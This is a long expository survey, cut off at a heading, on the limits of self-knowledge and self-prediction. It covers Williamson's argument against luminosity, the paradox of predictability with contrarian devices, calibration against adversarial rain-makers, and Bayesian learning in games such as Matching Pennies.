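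Goldstein and Waxman think the confidence requirement is often wrong, but that luminosity fails even without it. They define confidence as the chance that a person relies on a claim in nearby cases, which can be very different from a subjective probability. For example, someone who knows that a bag holds 99 red balls and one black one gives drawing a red ball a probability of 99%. But if a $1 ticket pays $1,000 when the ball is black, they will buy it every time. They never rely on the ball being red, so their confidence that it is red is 0.

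On Goldstein and Waxman's account, an ideally reliable person's confidence matches the objective chances. Suppose the cases that the woman cannot tell apart from her own are equally likely and extend equally far in both directions. If she is only just cold enough to feel cold, she does not feel cold in almost half of those cases, so her ideal confidence that she feels cold would be only slightly above one half. If knowledge requires high confidence, she does not know that she feels cold. This argument replaces the disputed safety premise with one that is much easier to accept, though the account of confidence is also open to dispute.

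### What is left of privileged access

Some philosophers accept Williamson's conclusion but defend a weaker claim about self-knowledge. One proposal is that people can always know they feel cold unless they are close to not feeling cold. Williamson dismissed such retreats as "a pointless compromise", but they do show how much self-knowledge his argument does not rule out, which is 49 of the 50 levels in the model above.

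Merlo offers a different compromise in *Privileged access without luminosity*, a chapter of Melis, Merlo and Wright's *Self-Knowledge and Knowledge A Priori* (2026). Merlo divides the traditional idea of privileged access into authority, which means that people's beliefs about their own minds are sound, and availability, which means that they can know what goes on in their minds. The argument does not threaten authority, because the woman may suspend judgement near the boundary. It threatens availability only if availability requires some particular condition, such as feeling cold, to be knowable every time it occurs. When she cannot know that she feels cold, she may still know that she feels barely cold, which is a good answer to the question of how cold she feels.

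Merlo compares this to owning a very good weather station. If the wind is blowing at 12.43 miles an hour, the station may show that its speed is between 12.3 and 12.5 but not that it is between 12.4 and 12.6. The owner misses some facts about the wind but still has a satisfactory answer about its speed. Merlo argues only that Williamson's argument is compatible with people having such comprehensive access to their minds, not that they have it.

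This solution works because the possible answers overlap. If the woman had to describe every feeling as "cold", "neutral" or "hot", with no overlap, she could not know the right answer near either boundary. Fewer categories would mean fewer boundaries, but even two categories have one. With overlapping ranges, a value near the edge of one can be well inside another. The thermostat's sensor may be wrong by half a degree, so a reading of 19.8 does not show that the room is below 20, but it does show that the room is between 19 and 21. A coarse description therefore avoids the problem of the margin for error if the agent can choose a range to suit the case. It does not help if the boundary is fixed in advance, as it is for a thermostat that has to come on at 19 degrees.

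Merlo grants that people can almost never know the most detailed facts about their own minds. A condition is maximally specific if even the slightest mental difference would end it. A person in such a condition is always at its boundary, so they are almost never in a position to know that they are in it. Merlo thinks defenders of privileged access can accept this, just as someone can see a painting clearly without seeing its atoms.

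Berker's own fallback is to ask for justified belief instead of knowledge. People can be justified in believing something false, so justification does not need a margin for error. Smithies sees a problem if this applies in both directions, so that the woman always has justification to believe she feels cold when she does, and to believe she does not feel cold when she doesn't. If she could also be justified in falsely believing that she felt cold, she would have justification for both sides of a contradiction. Her justified beliefs about whether she feels cold would therefore always have to be true, and Berker would lose the reason for exempting them from the margin for error.

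Others look for particular conditions that may be luminous. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) defends the luminosity of belief, while allowing that the argument against luminosity may work for knowledge. It uses Srinivasan's reply to Berker for the opposite purpose. If believing something is a matter of having enough confidence in it, then confidence and belief are constitutively connected, and a defender of luminosity can use that connection. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, argues that even if no significant mental state is luminous, mental events and processes may be.

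In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz grants the confidence requirement but still defends luminosity, using what David Chalmers calls direct phenomenal concepts. These take their content from an experience, as when the woman thinks "I feel like this". Such a thought changes with the feeling, so it is hard to see how it could be false. But she learns very little from it, because it does not place the feeling on either side of a boundary.

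### Discrete states and exact read-out

Williamson's argument requires only a gradual change and a judge whose responses also change gradually, so the woman need not be judging herself. A doctor using a brain scanner of limited precision might be just as unable to tell the last moment at which she feels cold from the next one. By contrast, Breuer's theorem requires an observer inside the system it measures, and Ismael's example requires the prediction to reach the box. A randomised forecast gives a contrarian program a consistent prediction, but it does not help here because nothing reacts to the woman's judgement. The limit applies to finite discrimination in general, and it matters for self-models because many philosophers thought the self was exempt.

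A computer's memory might be a better candidate for exemption. The thermostat program's heating flag is either 0 or 1, and an instruction that reads the flag normally returns its actual value. Srinivasan agrees that some possible creatures have luminous conditions. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0% to 80% at the instant the glass became half empty, she would know it was half empty whenever it was. Berker doubts that ordinary physical systems ever jump like this, but digital circuits come close. One common family of chips reads an input below 0.8 volts as 0 and an input above 2 volts as 1, and the outputs settle outside the range between. A reading taken while the voltage is crossing that range could return either value, so clocked circuits wait for it to settle. Once it has, every state very similar to a 1 is also a 1, so requiring a margin for error doesn't reduce the program's self-knowledge.

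A program with discrete states still needs a margin for error if it cannot read those states exactly. Suppose a counter goes up in whole numbers but the program can only estimate its value to within three. An estimate of 1,001 does not establish that the counter has reached 1,000. Smith's version of the argument assumes that neighbouring cases can be as similar as one likes, which is false of a counter. But the argument also works with coarser steps, as long as the agent cannot reliably tell neighbouring cases apart.

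With an exact read-out, the program can know any condition that it can compute exactly from its registers before they change. It can know that the flag is 1, or that its latest stored reading or the average of its last thousand readings is below 20, even if that average moves in tiny steps. Merlo mentions a similar possibility for people, an infallible neuroscientist whose report would have differed if the person's mind had been even slightly different. Someone who relied on such reports might know even a maximally specific condition. The capacity limit would remain, because a program that can read any one register exactly still has nowhere to store a copy of them all.

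The exemption does not cover anything the program learns through a sensor. The program can know that its stored reading is 19.8 without knowing that the room is below 20, and the same applies to its battery voltage and chip temperature. In the contaminated rooms where Wyeth's cleaning robot works, radiation could easily have flipped the bit the robot reads, so it may not know what its memory holds even when it reads it correctly. Conditions without an exact definition in terms of registers are even harder to know. If being undecided is a gradual pattern across millions of registers, an agent could read each of them perfectly and still need a margin for error to judge whether it is undecided.

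## The view that only contrived cases are affected

An agent that reads its own registers perfectly can still be wrong about its next action, because it may react to its own forecast. Philosophers call the extreme case the paradox of predictability. In a deterministic world, Laplace's demon should be able to predict anything, yet a device built from two lamps and some wire can do the opposite of any prediction it is given. Some philosophers conclude that no part of the world can fully predict the rest, however much it knows. Others conclude only that people can build such devices, and that agents with no wish to defy forecasts are mostly unaffected.

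### Must an agent accept a prediction of its own choice?

Karl Popper started the debate in 1950. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper saw a physical and a logical obstacle to self-prediction. The physical obstacle is that once a system learns something about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's behaviour, so the predictor has to predict itself. The logical obstacle comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Popper argued that a computer could not predict whether it could later answer certain questions of this kind. That obstacle seems avoidable, because a computer that always responds to such questions with an error message can easily predict that it will.

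Donald MacKay asked what a person should believe about their own future if the brain were as mechanical as clockwork. Suppose scientists scan Peter's brain, predict its exact state at noon, and keep the prediction to themselves. They may well be right. But if Peter reads the prediction at eleven and believes it, his brain contains a belief that the scientists left out, so their prediction is out of date. They could write a second prediction that allows for his believing it. That one would be correct, but only if he believed it, so he would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no prediction of Peter's choice is one he must accept regardless of what he decides to believe.

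MacKay's argument works best for exact brain states. Takács uses it to argue that nobody could be certain of their own future decisions, even with complete information about their brain. But although believing a forecast changes someone's brain, it need not change their decision. If Peter is hungry and doesn't care about forecasts, "Peter will have lunch" may be true whether he believes it or not. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a detailed state self-model than to a policy self-model, unless the forecast can affect the agent's choice.

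### An agent that acts against any forecast

Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes an agent whose choice is as sensitive as possible to predictions of it. The agent can respond to a prediction without being told what it is. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a bad driver, who sees that the insurer expects another accident and starts to drive carefully. A more determined agent could work out the prediction from the same data the predictor used and then do something else.

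Scriven's agent chooses rationally between at least two options, and gains more from being unpredictable than from getting its best option instead of its worst. Suppose coffee is worth 5 to a customer, tea is worth 4, and choosing the unpredicted drink adds 2. If the prediction is coffee, she gets 5 from coffee and 6 from tea. If it is tea, she gets 4 from tea and 7 from coffee. Either way, she does best by choosing the drink that wasn't predicted.

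Scriven also assumes that she knows what data the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it. Suppose the data implied that she would order coffee. She would see this and order tea, so the data must either contain a falsehood or not imply what she will order. Scriven contrasts this with a case where someone merely keeps a correct prediction secret, since here even a fully informed predictor has no correct prediction.

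Scriven uses an experiment to answer the objection that the customer could not defy a predictor who really knew everything. Someone guesses aloud whether a subject will turn his head left or right, and the subject does the opposite. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have said. If the subject defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. The power to defy a prediction is thus easy to demonstrate, and Scriven notes that it is also easy to program into a computer.

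Scriven points out that even a perfect contrarian can falsify at most one fewer predictor than it has options. If one friend predicts that a customer will order coffee, another predicts tea, and the café serves nothing else, any order will match one of the predictions.

### What the device needs

Ismael's red and green box is simpler than Scriven's customer because it doesn't need to calculate anything, but the prediction must still reach it before it acts. In Takács's version, a supercomputer has to press a red or blue button at 11:59 to predict which of two bulbs will be lit at noon, and a sensor uses the remaining minute to select the other bulb. If the computer could wait until noon to press the button, the sensor would have no time to react.

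The prediction must also arrive in a form that the device can use. A box that responds to the word "green" will not respond to a wavelength in nanometres unless it can translate one into the other. Finally, the device must respond to each prediction with an output other than the one predicted, and it must not malfunction. The same box with two wires crossed might produce the predicted output.

None of these conditions requires the predictor to make a mistake about physics. Dorst observes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a device can tolerate small uncertainties. If the green light comes on whenever a lever is within a certain range, a predictor with slightly imprecise measurements can know how the device will respond to each input and still be wrong whatever it announces.

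### Whether predictor and avoider can both finish

In 1966, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in the version of Scriven's argument where the agent, which they call the avoider, works out the prediction for itself. Scriven assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough computing time to finish, even though the predictor has to allow for the avoider's calculations and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's.

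Suppose the predictor and the avoider each need at least one more step than the other has. If the avoider has 1,000 steps, a predictor with 1,001 can finish and be right, because the avoider runs out of time before it can discover the prediction. An avoider with 1,002 steps can defeat that predictor, and a predictor with 1,003 can defeat that avoider. But no pair of numbers lets both finish, since each would have to be larger than the other. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that real requirements are more compatible than these.

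Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some possible avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that some avoider is beyond every possible predictor. One could try to reach it by giving the avoider unlimited time, but then the predictor can have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, so their time requirements would be compatible. The requirements are incompatible only if both go on calculating forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

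This is a good objection to Scriven's proof, but it does not apply to Ismael's box or to an agent that consults its own forecast before choosing, because both receive the prediction ready-made.

### Predicting the last domino

In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues that even the version with a revealed prediction shows very little. In his example, five dominoes stand in a row and someone is about to topple the first. A heavy block fits into either of two slots beside the last domino. In one slot it props the domino up, and in the other it lets it fall. The player has to place the block to predict whether the last domino will fall, but the propping slot means "it will fall" and the other slot means "it will stand".

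Nobody can give a right answer under these rules, although the dominoes are perfectly predictable. Described without the word "predict", the task is to make the domino fall while propping it up, or make it stand while leaving it unsupported. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that one cannot predict something while acting to make the prediction false. Swapping the meanings of the slots would make every answer right without changing anything about the dominoes.

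Swapping the meanings would not defeat Scriven's avoider, because the avoider responds to what the predictor concludes, whereas the dominoes respond to the position of the block, whatever that position means. Lewis and Richardson say that people often suggest the predictor should make a prediction and then reverse it, but the avoider will defy the final version no matter how many times the predictor does this. So an agent that has learned to read a faulty internal gauge upside down can predict itself correctly, but only if it does not also react to the corrected reading.

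Syrakos then replaces the player with a computer that simulates the whole room, itself included, and moves the block according to the result. To simulate its own arm moving the block, the computer needs to have computed already whether the domino will fall or stand. Whichever outcome it assumes, the simulation produces the opposite one, so the computer can repeat this forever without reaching an answer. Dzhafarov, in a signed review of the paper, calls a similar condition "predictive paralysis" and compares it to the liar paradox, but disagrees with Syrakos's claim that the paradox of predictability has no bearing on determinism or free will. For an agent that models itself, paralysis may be a more realistic danger than a false forecast, because the agent may have to act before its self-model produces a forecast.

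Anyone who doesn't reveal their prediction to the system they are predicting avoids these difficulties. For example, someone who watches a colleague type "green" into Ismael's box can write a correct prediction, "red", on a slip of paper.

### Inside and outside the world

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the debate in 2010 by distinguishing embedded predictors, which are part of the world they predict, from external ones, which are not. Takács reports that they found that even an embedded predictor with unlimited knowledge and computing power would fail if it had to reveal its prediction to a contrarian device. An external predictor would avoid this problem because its prediction would not be an event in the world that the device could react to. It could foresee that the embedded predictor would say "green" and that the device would then flash red.

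The laws and starting conditions of a deterministic world settle both what the embedded predictor will say and what the box will do, but nothing guarantees that the two will match, as they must for the prediction to be correct. Rummens and Cuypers are right that this problem cannot arise for an external predictor of the kind they describe. But being inside the world is not enough to cause it, since the person with the slip of paper is inside too. The problem arises when a prediction affects what it predicts, and embedded predictors are vulnerable because they cannot completely rule that out. Ismael thinks one can ignore such effects when predicting the tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but that they are very disruptive in social life, where people respond to what others expect of them.

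Ismael has drawn two different conclusions from the paradox about why no embedded being could predict everything, the earlier of which concerns the laws of nature. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) considers a person whose policy is to act against any revealed prediction. Dorst, who defends Ismael's argument from such cases, explains that it supports the Humean view, on which laws are patterns in everything that ever happens and do not force events to happen. On that view, the laws depend partly on what contrarian devices will do, so a predictor that is going to meet one cannot already know all the laws.

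By 2019 Ismael had moved to an explanation based on missing information. To deduce a future event from the laws, a predictor needs to know that nothing it has overlooked will interfere. That requires knowing the total state of the world, which no part of the world can know. Under relativity, for example, influences may arrive between the prediction and the event from places too far away for any signal to have reached the predictor before it made the prediction.

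Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that neither determinism nor an all-knowing being is needed to produce the contradiction. Nobody can correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow if hearing the prediction will make you choose something else. Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but would still like to know why, much as a mathematician may want a proof that explains a theorem as well as establishing it. There may be such an explanation for Laplace's demon, but the red and green box doesn't need one. A person with its wiring diagram would fail even if they knew nothing about distant stars or the ultimate nature of laws, and learning more physics would not help them.

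### Whether the halting problem is behind it

Victor Gijsbers rejects the idea that an external predictor is safe from being proved wrong. As Takács recounts the argument, the predictor must reach its prediction by some method. If that method is an algorithm that a device in the world can also run, the device can compute the prediction and do the opposite, even if the predictor never reveals anything.

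Gijsbers compares this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that submits its own text to the first, runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever", so either answer would be wrong. Since the proof does not depend on where the first program runs, Gijsbers concludes that embeddedness is not the source of the paradox. Rummens replied in 2024 that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in a computer's memory or a state of a brain, and that Turing's result is a formal construction with no bearing on human agents.

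Syrakos objects more specifically that the halting problem is about what a program will do over an unlimited time, whereas the paradox is about which lamp will be lit at noon. One can always find a program's state after a trillion steps by running it for that many steps.

A version of Turing's argument does work with a deadline. A program can run a given predictor on its own text and, if the predictor finishes in time, do the opposite of what it predicted. No predictor can therefore be right about the program built to defy it. But that program takes slightly longer than the predictor it defies, so a slower predictor can forecast it by running it. Lewis and Richardson made the same point about computing time, that every predictor has an avoider and every avoider has a predictor. The need for extra time also limits the threat to an external predictor that simulates the whole world, because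 a device inside that world would have to complete the same simulation, including its own part in it, before it acted.

### A predictor that needs to be right only 95% of the time

These writers mostly discuss predictors that never fail, but their arguments have different implications for one that is allowed to fail one time in twenty. If the 95% target applies to all of a predictor's forecasts, whether the predictor can meet it depends on how many of them reach a contrarian. A predictor that makes 1,000 forecasts and has to reveal 30 of them to contrarian devices can still be right 97% of the time. If it has to reveal 60, it can be right at most 94% of the time. Rummens and Cuypers could accept this without giving up their distinction, because each of the 30 forecasts would still be bound to fail. Ismael could add that the number of forecasts that reach a contrarian depends on the subject,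 and would be far lower for tides than for elections. For Lewis and Richardson, the forecasts at risk would also include those about avoiders, but only if the avoiders have enough time to work them out.

Gijsbers's argument is also compatible with the view that only contrived cases are affected. Turing's proof shows that every predictor fails on at least one program, and adding idle instructions to that program produces infinitely many more on which the predictor fails. But, like Wolpert's first theorem, this does not settle how often anyone will meet such a case.

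If the target applies to forecasts delivered to a single working box, the predictor will be right 0% of the time. Scriven argues that statistical forecasts are no safer, because an agent told that it will turn left 95% of the time can turn left 5% of the time instead. Syrakos similarly suggests that a person could discredit a probabilistic forecast by always taking the least likely action. But neither strategy defeats a forecast of even odds between two options. Defeating that forecast as well takes a reaction that changes abruptly at some point as the forecast probability varies, as it did for the boxes that received probabilities.

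Tolerating some error helps much more when the agent is only mildly contrary. If someone defies a random 5% of the forecasts they hear and complies with the rest, every revealed forecast has a 95% chance of being right. Many agents are not contrary about their own decisions. Ismael points out that the question "What am I about to decide?" usually works in the opposite way to the box, because whatever answer the agent settles on becomes the decision, which makes the answer correct. Whether ordinary agents undermine their forecasts unintentionally is a separate question, since the contrarian case requires all of the following conditions.

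| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The device receives the prediction or can work it out | A secret prediction can be right, even about a device that would have defied it |
| It has the prediction before it acts | It cannot react, so the prediction can be right; this is how a predictor with more computing time beats an avoider |
| It can use the prediction in the form it arrives in | The prediction has no more effect than a secret one, unless the device happens to react to it in some other way |
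| It reliably does something other than what the prediction states | A device that complies makes every prediction true; one that defies 5% of them at random leaves 95% true |
| The prediction rules out at least one thing the device can do | "Red or green" is always right, but uninformative |

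## Do the impossibility theorems hold when small errors are allowed?

A contrarian who hears every forecast can make every definite forecast wrong, but forecasts of probability can be judged more leniently, by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and so on. The statistician Philip Dawid studied this standard in 1982. It doesn't require the forecast for any single day to be right, so a forecaster might meet it even against a contrarian. Allowing small errors does make this possible, within limits, but it helps much less when two agents try to learn each other's strategies.

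### A rain-maker who hears the forecast

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) considers an agent who controls the event and hears the forecast before acting. Suppose a rain-maker makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Then it always rains when the forecast is 30%, making that forecast 70 points too low, and never rains when the forecast is 60%, making that forecast 60 points too high.

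To score a forecaster over *T* days, we group the days by forecast and average the gaps:

*K* = Σ (*n*(*c*)/*T*) · |*a*(*c*) − *c*|

Here *n*(*c*) is the number of days with forecast *c*, and *a*(*c*) is the share of those days on which it rained. Against this rain-maker every gap is at least 50 points, so *K* never falls below 0.5. Oakes and Dawid used this kind of weather in 1985 to prove that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated against every possible sequence. A rain-maker who knows the forecaster's deterministic procedure can run it instead of hearing the forecast. V'yugin (2008) notes in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that the forecaster fails even if we sort the days into just two coarse groups, one for forecasts below one half and one for all other forecasts.

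The forecaster can do much better by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose the forecaster announces either 49% or 51%, and the rain-maker knows the odds of each announcement but has to act before hearing it. The rain-maker makes it rain whenever 49% is the likelier announcement. On odd days the forecaster says 51% with probability 0.51, so it stays dry. On even days the forecaster says 49% with probability 0.51, so it rains. This is what happens on average over 200 days:

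| | Forecast of 49% | Forecast of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Odd days (all dry) | 49 | 51 |
| Even days (all wet) | 51 | 49 |
| Share of days with rain | 51% | 49% |

Each forecast is now only two points out. With forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%, and odds of 0.501, each would be 0.2 points out.

All of this depends on hiding the random draw from the rain-maker. Because the rain-maker chooses the weather without knowing the forecast, wet and dry days are spread almost evenly over the two forecasts. If the rain-maker heard the forecast first, it would rain on every day with a 49% forecast and on no day with a 51% forecast, and both forecasts would be 51 points out. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) compares the forecaster to a player in a zero-sum game, whose best random strategy stops being best once the opponent knows which move it has produced. Theorists therefore usually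 assume an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*).

The trick with odd and even days works against one particular rain-maker. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that a randomising forecaster can come as close to calibration as it likes against any rain-maker who does not see the forecaster's random draw. Their 2011 survey, *Calibration*, gives a short proof. It treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster loses whatever the rain-maker gains, and it allows only the forecasts 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1. If the rain-maker had to reveal a strategy first, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest permitted forecast, and be nearly calibrated. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game of this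 kind, a player who may randomise can guarantee as good an average result without seeing the opponent's strategy as with seeing it. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that is nearly calibrated against every rain-maker, even if it knows nothing about the weather.

Part of the impossibility remains. V'yugin shows that if the permitted forecasts are always at least Δ apart, a rain-maker who knows the odds can stop the error from settling below Δ/4. The error here is the sum of the errors of all forecasts on one side of 50%, divided by the total number of days. With forecasts of 49% and 51%, Δ/4 is half a percentage point, and the forecaster in the table has an error of one percentage point by the same measure. A forecaster can lower this limit by using more decimal places, but can bring it to zero only by continuing to add them indefinitely.

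### Forecasts that cannot be secret

The theorem about randomised forecasts does not cover an agent that consults a forecast of its own choice, because it requires the draw to stay hidden from whoever determines the outcome until they have acted. If one part of the agent draws the forecast and another part reads it before choosing, the second part is in the same position as a rain-maker who hears the announcement before deciding whether to make it rain. The agent could keep the draw hidden from itself until it had chosen, but then it would not be using the forecast to choose.

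Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, found a standard that a forecaster can meet even when its forecasts are public. They give each forecast *f* a weight *w*(*f*) between 0 and 1, and measure the average of *w*(*f*)(*X* − *f*) over all days, where *X* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Ordinary calibration allows weights that jump, such as 1 for forecasts within a small range and 0 outside it, but Kakade and Foster allow only weights that change continuously with the forecast. They construct a deterministic procedure for which the average goes to zero for all such weights and any weather.

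Foster and Hart's example shows the effect of the changed standard. The rain-maker hears every forecast, and the forecaster alternates between 50.01% and 49.99%. It rains every second day, always after the lower forecast. If we pool the two forecasts, or weight them almost equally, the errors cancel. Perdomo's pollster relied on the same cancellation by randomising between two nearly equal forecasts, but this forecaster needs no randomness. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can make the errors cancel in this way against any rain-maker while remembering only a fixed number of recent days.

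Random rounding can also bring a forecast close to ordinary calibration. Suppose the public forecast is 0.8606. An observer who privately rounds it to 0.87 with probability 0.06, and to 0.86 otherwise, will be nearly calibrated in the ordinary sense, provided that the weather does not depend on the rounding. The observer has to hide only the last digit of the rounded forecast. As Kakade and Foster point out, an adversary who almost knows the forecast still cannot defeat it.

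Foster and Hart argue that pooling nearby forecasts does decision-makers very little harm. A traveller who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70% hardly cares what to do at exactly 70%, and can switch gradually from one choice to the other. The argument is reasonable if the traveller does switch gradually. But another traveller might take an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%. If the forecast is 50.01% before every dry day and 49.99% before every rainy one, this traveller carries an umbrella on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one. An agent that reacts sharply to its own forecasts, as contrarians do, therefore benefits much less from continuous calibration than one that reacts smoothly.

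Even ordinary calibration is a modest achievement, since the forecaster in all of these examples says "about 50%" every day with no idea what will happen next. Foster and Hart call the word "forecasting" a misnomer and suggest "backcasting", because the procedure chooses each forecast so that its error will tend to offset past errors, whatever the weather does. Foster and Vohra note that if dry and wet days alternate, someone who says 50% every day is as perfectly calibrated as someone who predicts every day correctly. They also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni which implies that stricter tests would not separate the two. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and almost always passes a person who knows the true chances, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it just as reliably by randomising.

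Allowing small errors therefore removes most of the impossibility that Oakes and Dawid proved, but mainly because calibration measures averages. A contrarian agent with a calibrated self-model knows how often it turns left but still cannot predict its next turn.

### Two learners playing matching pennies

Wolpert's bound of 1/4 on the product of two devices' accuracies applies to fixed odds and single answers, but players who meet repeatedly can learn. In a 1993 model by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, each player has a prior over the other's strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it. A strategy is a complete rule that gives a move, or the odds of each move, after every possible history. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each prior contains a grain of truth, the players eventually predict each other well and behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium,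 where nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

Priors that meet the condition are hard to find because the class of strategies must be wide enough to be interesting and also contain the best responses of players who consider everything in the class possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of its strategies cooperates until some set round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, some best responses fall outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the things it is learning about.

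Matching Pennies shows why. In each round, one player wins a dollar if the two coins match, and the other wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose for simplicity that the players care only about the current round, that both use deterministic strategies, and that both priors contain a grain of truth. Each player then learns to predict the other's next move with near certainty. But someone loses every round, and the loser could have won by turning over their own coin, so a loser who foresaw the other's move was not playing a best response. If both players do play best responses, their priors therefore cannot both contain a grain of truth, and at least one player is using a strategy that the other considered impossible.

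### Why near-best responses do not help

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if players optimise against beliefs that are diverse enough, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result. Wyeth and colleagues summarise the result as a conflict between four conditions on a class of strategies. The conflict arises in games where no move is always at least as good as the others, and where players do worse by committing to a definite move first than by replying to one.

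- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the class, so are simple modifications of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- Purity: for every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only ever makes moves to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.
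- Consistency: each player always has a near-best response in the class.

Consistency requires only a near-best response (an "ε-best response" in the papers), so the theorem already allows for small errors. The conflict in Matching Pennies shows why they do not help. Suppose the matcher has a near-best response *S* in the class. By purity, the class also contains a deterministic strategy *D*, and *S* makes each of *D*'s moves with a probability of, say, more than 40%. By symmetry, the class contains a strategy that always does the opposite of *D*, and the matcher has to allow for a mismatcher who uses it.

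Suppose the matcher faces this mismatcher and, by chance, keeps making *D*'s moves. By learnability, the matcher comes to predict the mismatcher's moves, say with 99% confidence. The matcher then expects *D*'s next move to win with 1% probability and the other move with 99%. But *S* still makes *D*'s move more than 40% of the time, so it falls short of the best response by more than 39 cents a round. This contradicts the assumption that *S* is a near-best response.

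If we raise the 40% in the purity condition to just under 50%, the shortfall rises to almost 50 cents. In this game, relaxing the demand for best responses removes Nachbar's impossibility only if players tolerate a loss of about 50 cents when the prize is one dollar. A player can meet that standard against every possible opponent by tossing a coin every round, without learning anything.

How much this matters depends on the game. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to learn only optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible, to converge to equilibrium. This weaker requirement is consistent in many games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This makes sense for two drivers who want to choose the same side of a narrow road, since a predictable driver helps the other, whereas a predictable player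 loses in Matching Pennies.

### Slightly different payoffs

Tossing coins, as both players do in the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, might avoid the problem, but a player who maximises expected payoff has a reason to do so only if both moves look equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if even small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, change the players' payoffs, then with probability 1 the players fail to learn to predict each other and do not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

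Suppose the matcher receives a bonus of *x* dollars for matching on heads, where *x* is a random real number between 0 and 0.01. If *q* is the matcher's probability that the mismatcher will play heads, heads is worth *q*(1 + *x*) and tails is worth 1 − *q*. These are equal only if *q* = 1/(2 + *x*). We can number the possible finite histories 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a prior fixed before *x* is drawn gives a numbered list of values of *q*. The chance that *x* satisfies the equation for any *q* on this list is zero. The matcher therefore always strictly prefers one move and never tosses a coin. If the same is true of the mismatcher, both play deterministically, and the earlier contradiction returns.

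Allowing small errors affects Foster and Young's argument much more than Nachbar's. If *q* is 1/2 and the bonus is one cent, heads is worth 50.5 cents and tails 50 cents, so tossing a coin costs the matcher a quarter of a cent. Players who accept a loss that small can randomise whenever the two moves look nearly equal in value, so they no longer need exact ties. Nachbar's conditions would still conflict if the class satisfied purity.

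### Giving up purity

Leike and colleagues solve the grain-of-truth problem with reflective oracles, which are idealised sources of answers that randomise when a definite answer would make itself false. Their class contains everything a program can compute with such an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues, who used the same kind of class for Self-AIXI, later refined the construction. Because the oracle may answer at random when two moves are equally good, the best response in the class may be random. Deterministic best responses exist mathematically, but a program typically cannot compute them even with the oracle.

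Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that the class therefore violates purity. They number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round *t*, asks the oracle whether program number *t* is more likely than not to play heads, then does the opposite of the answer. If program *t* is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in that round, so every deterministic strategy in the class makes at least one move that this one could not make. The contrarian strategy is itself on the list. If it is number 5,000, then in round 5,000 it asks about its own move, and the oracle has to answer at random.

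The other three conditions hold. The class contains a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in it, so players who use this mixture as a prior can learn any of them. The class is also closed under computable modifications and contains best responses. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who use this prior and know which game they are playing eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if they care little about the future, they end up playing heads about half the time.

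Players who do not know the game may never reach an equilibrium, even if each player's prior contains a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues where both priors contain one, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three, and the second could do better by playing tails more often. But under each player's prior, any departure from this routine probably leads to zero reward forever, so neither departs from it and they never reach an equilibrium.

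Leike and colleagues avoid such traps with Thompson sampling. Each agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The probability that each agent is playing a near-best response approaches 1, even if the agents don't know at first that there are other players.

### Exact ties and a shared oracle

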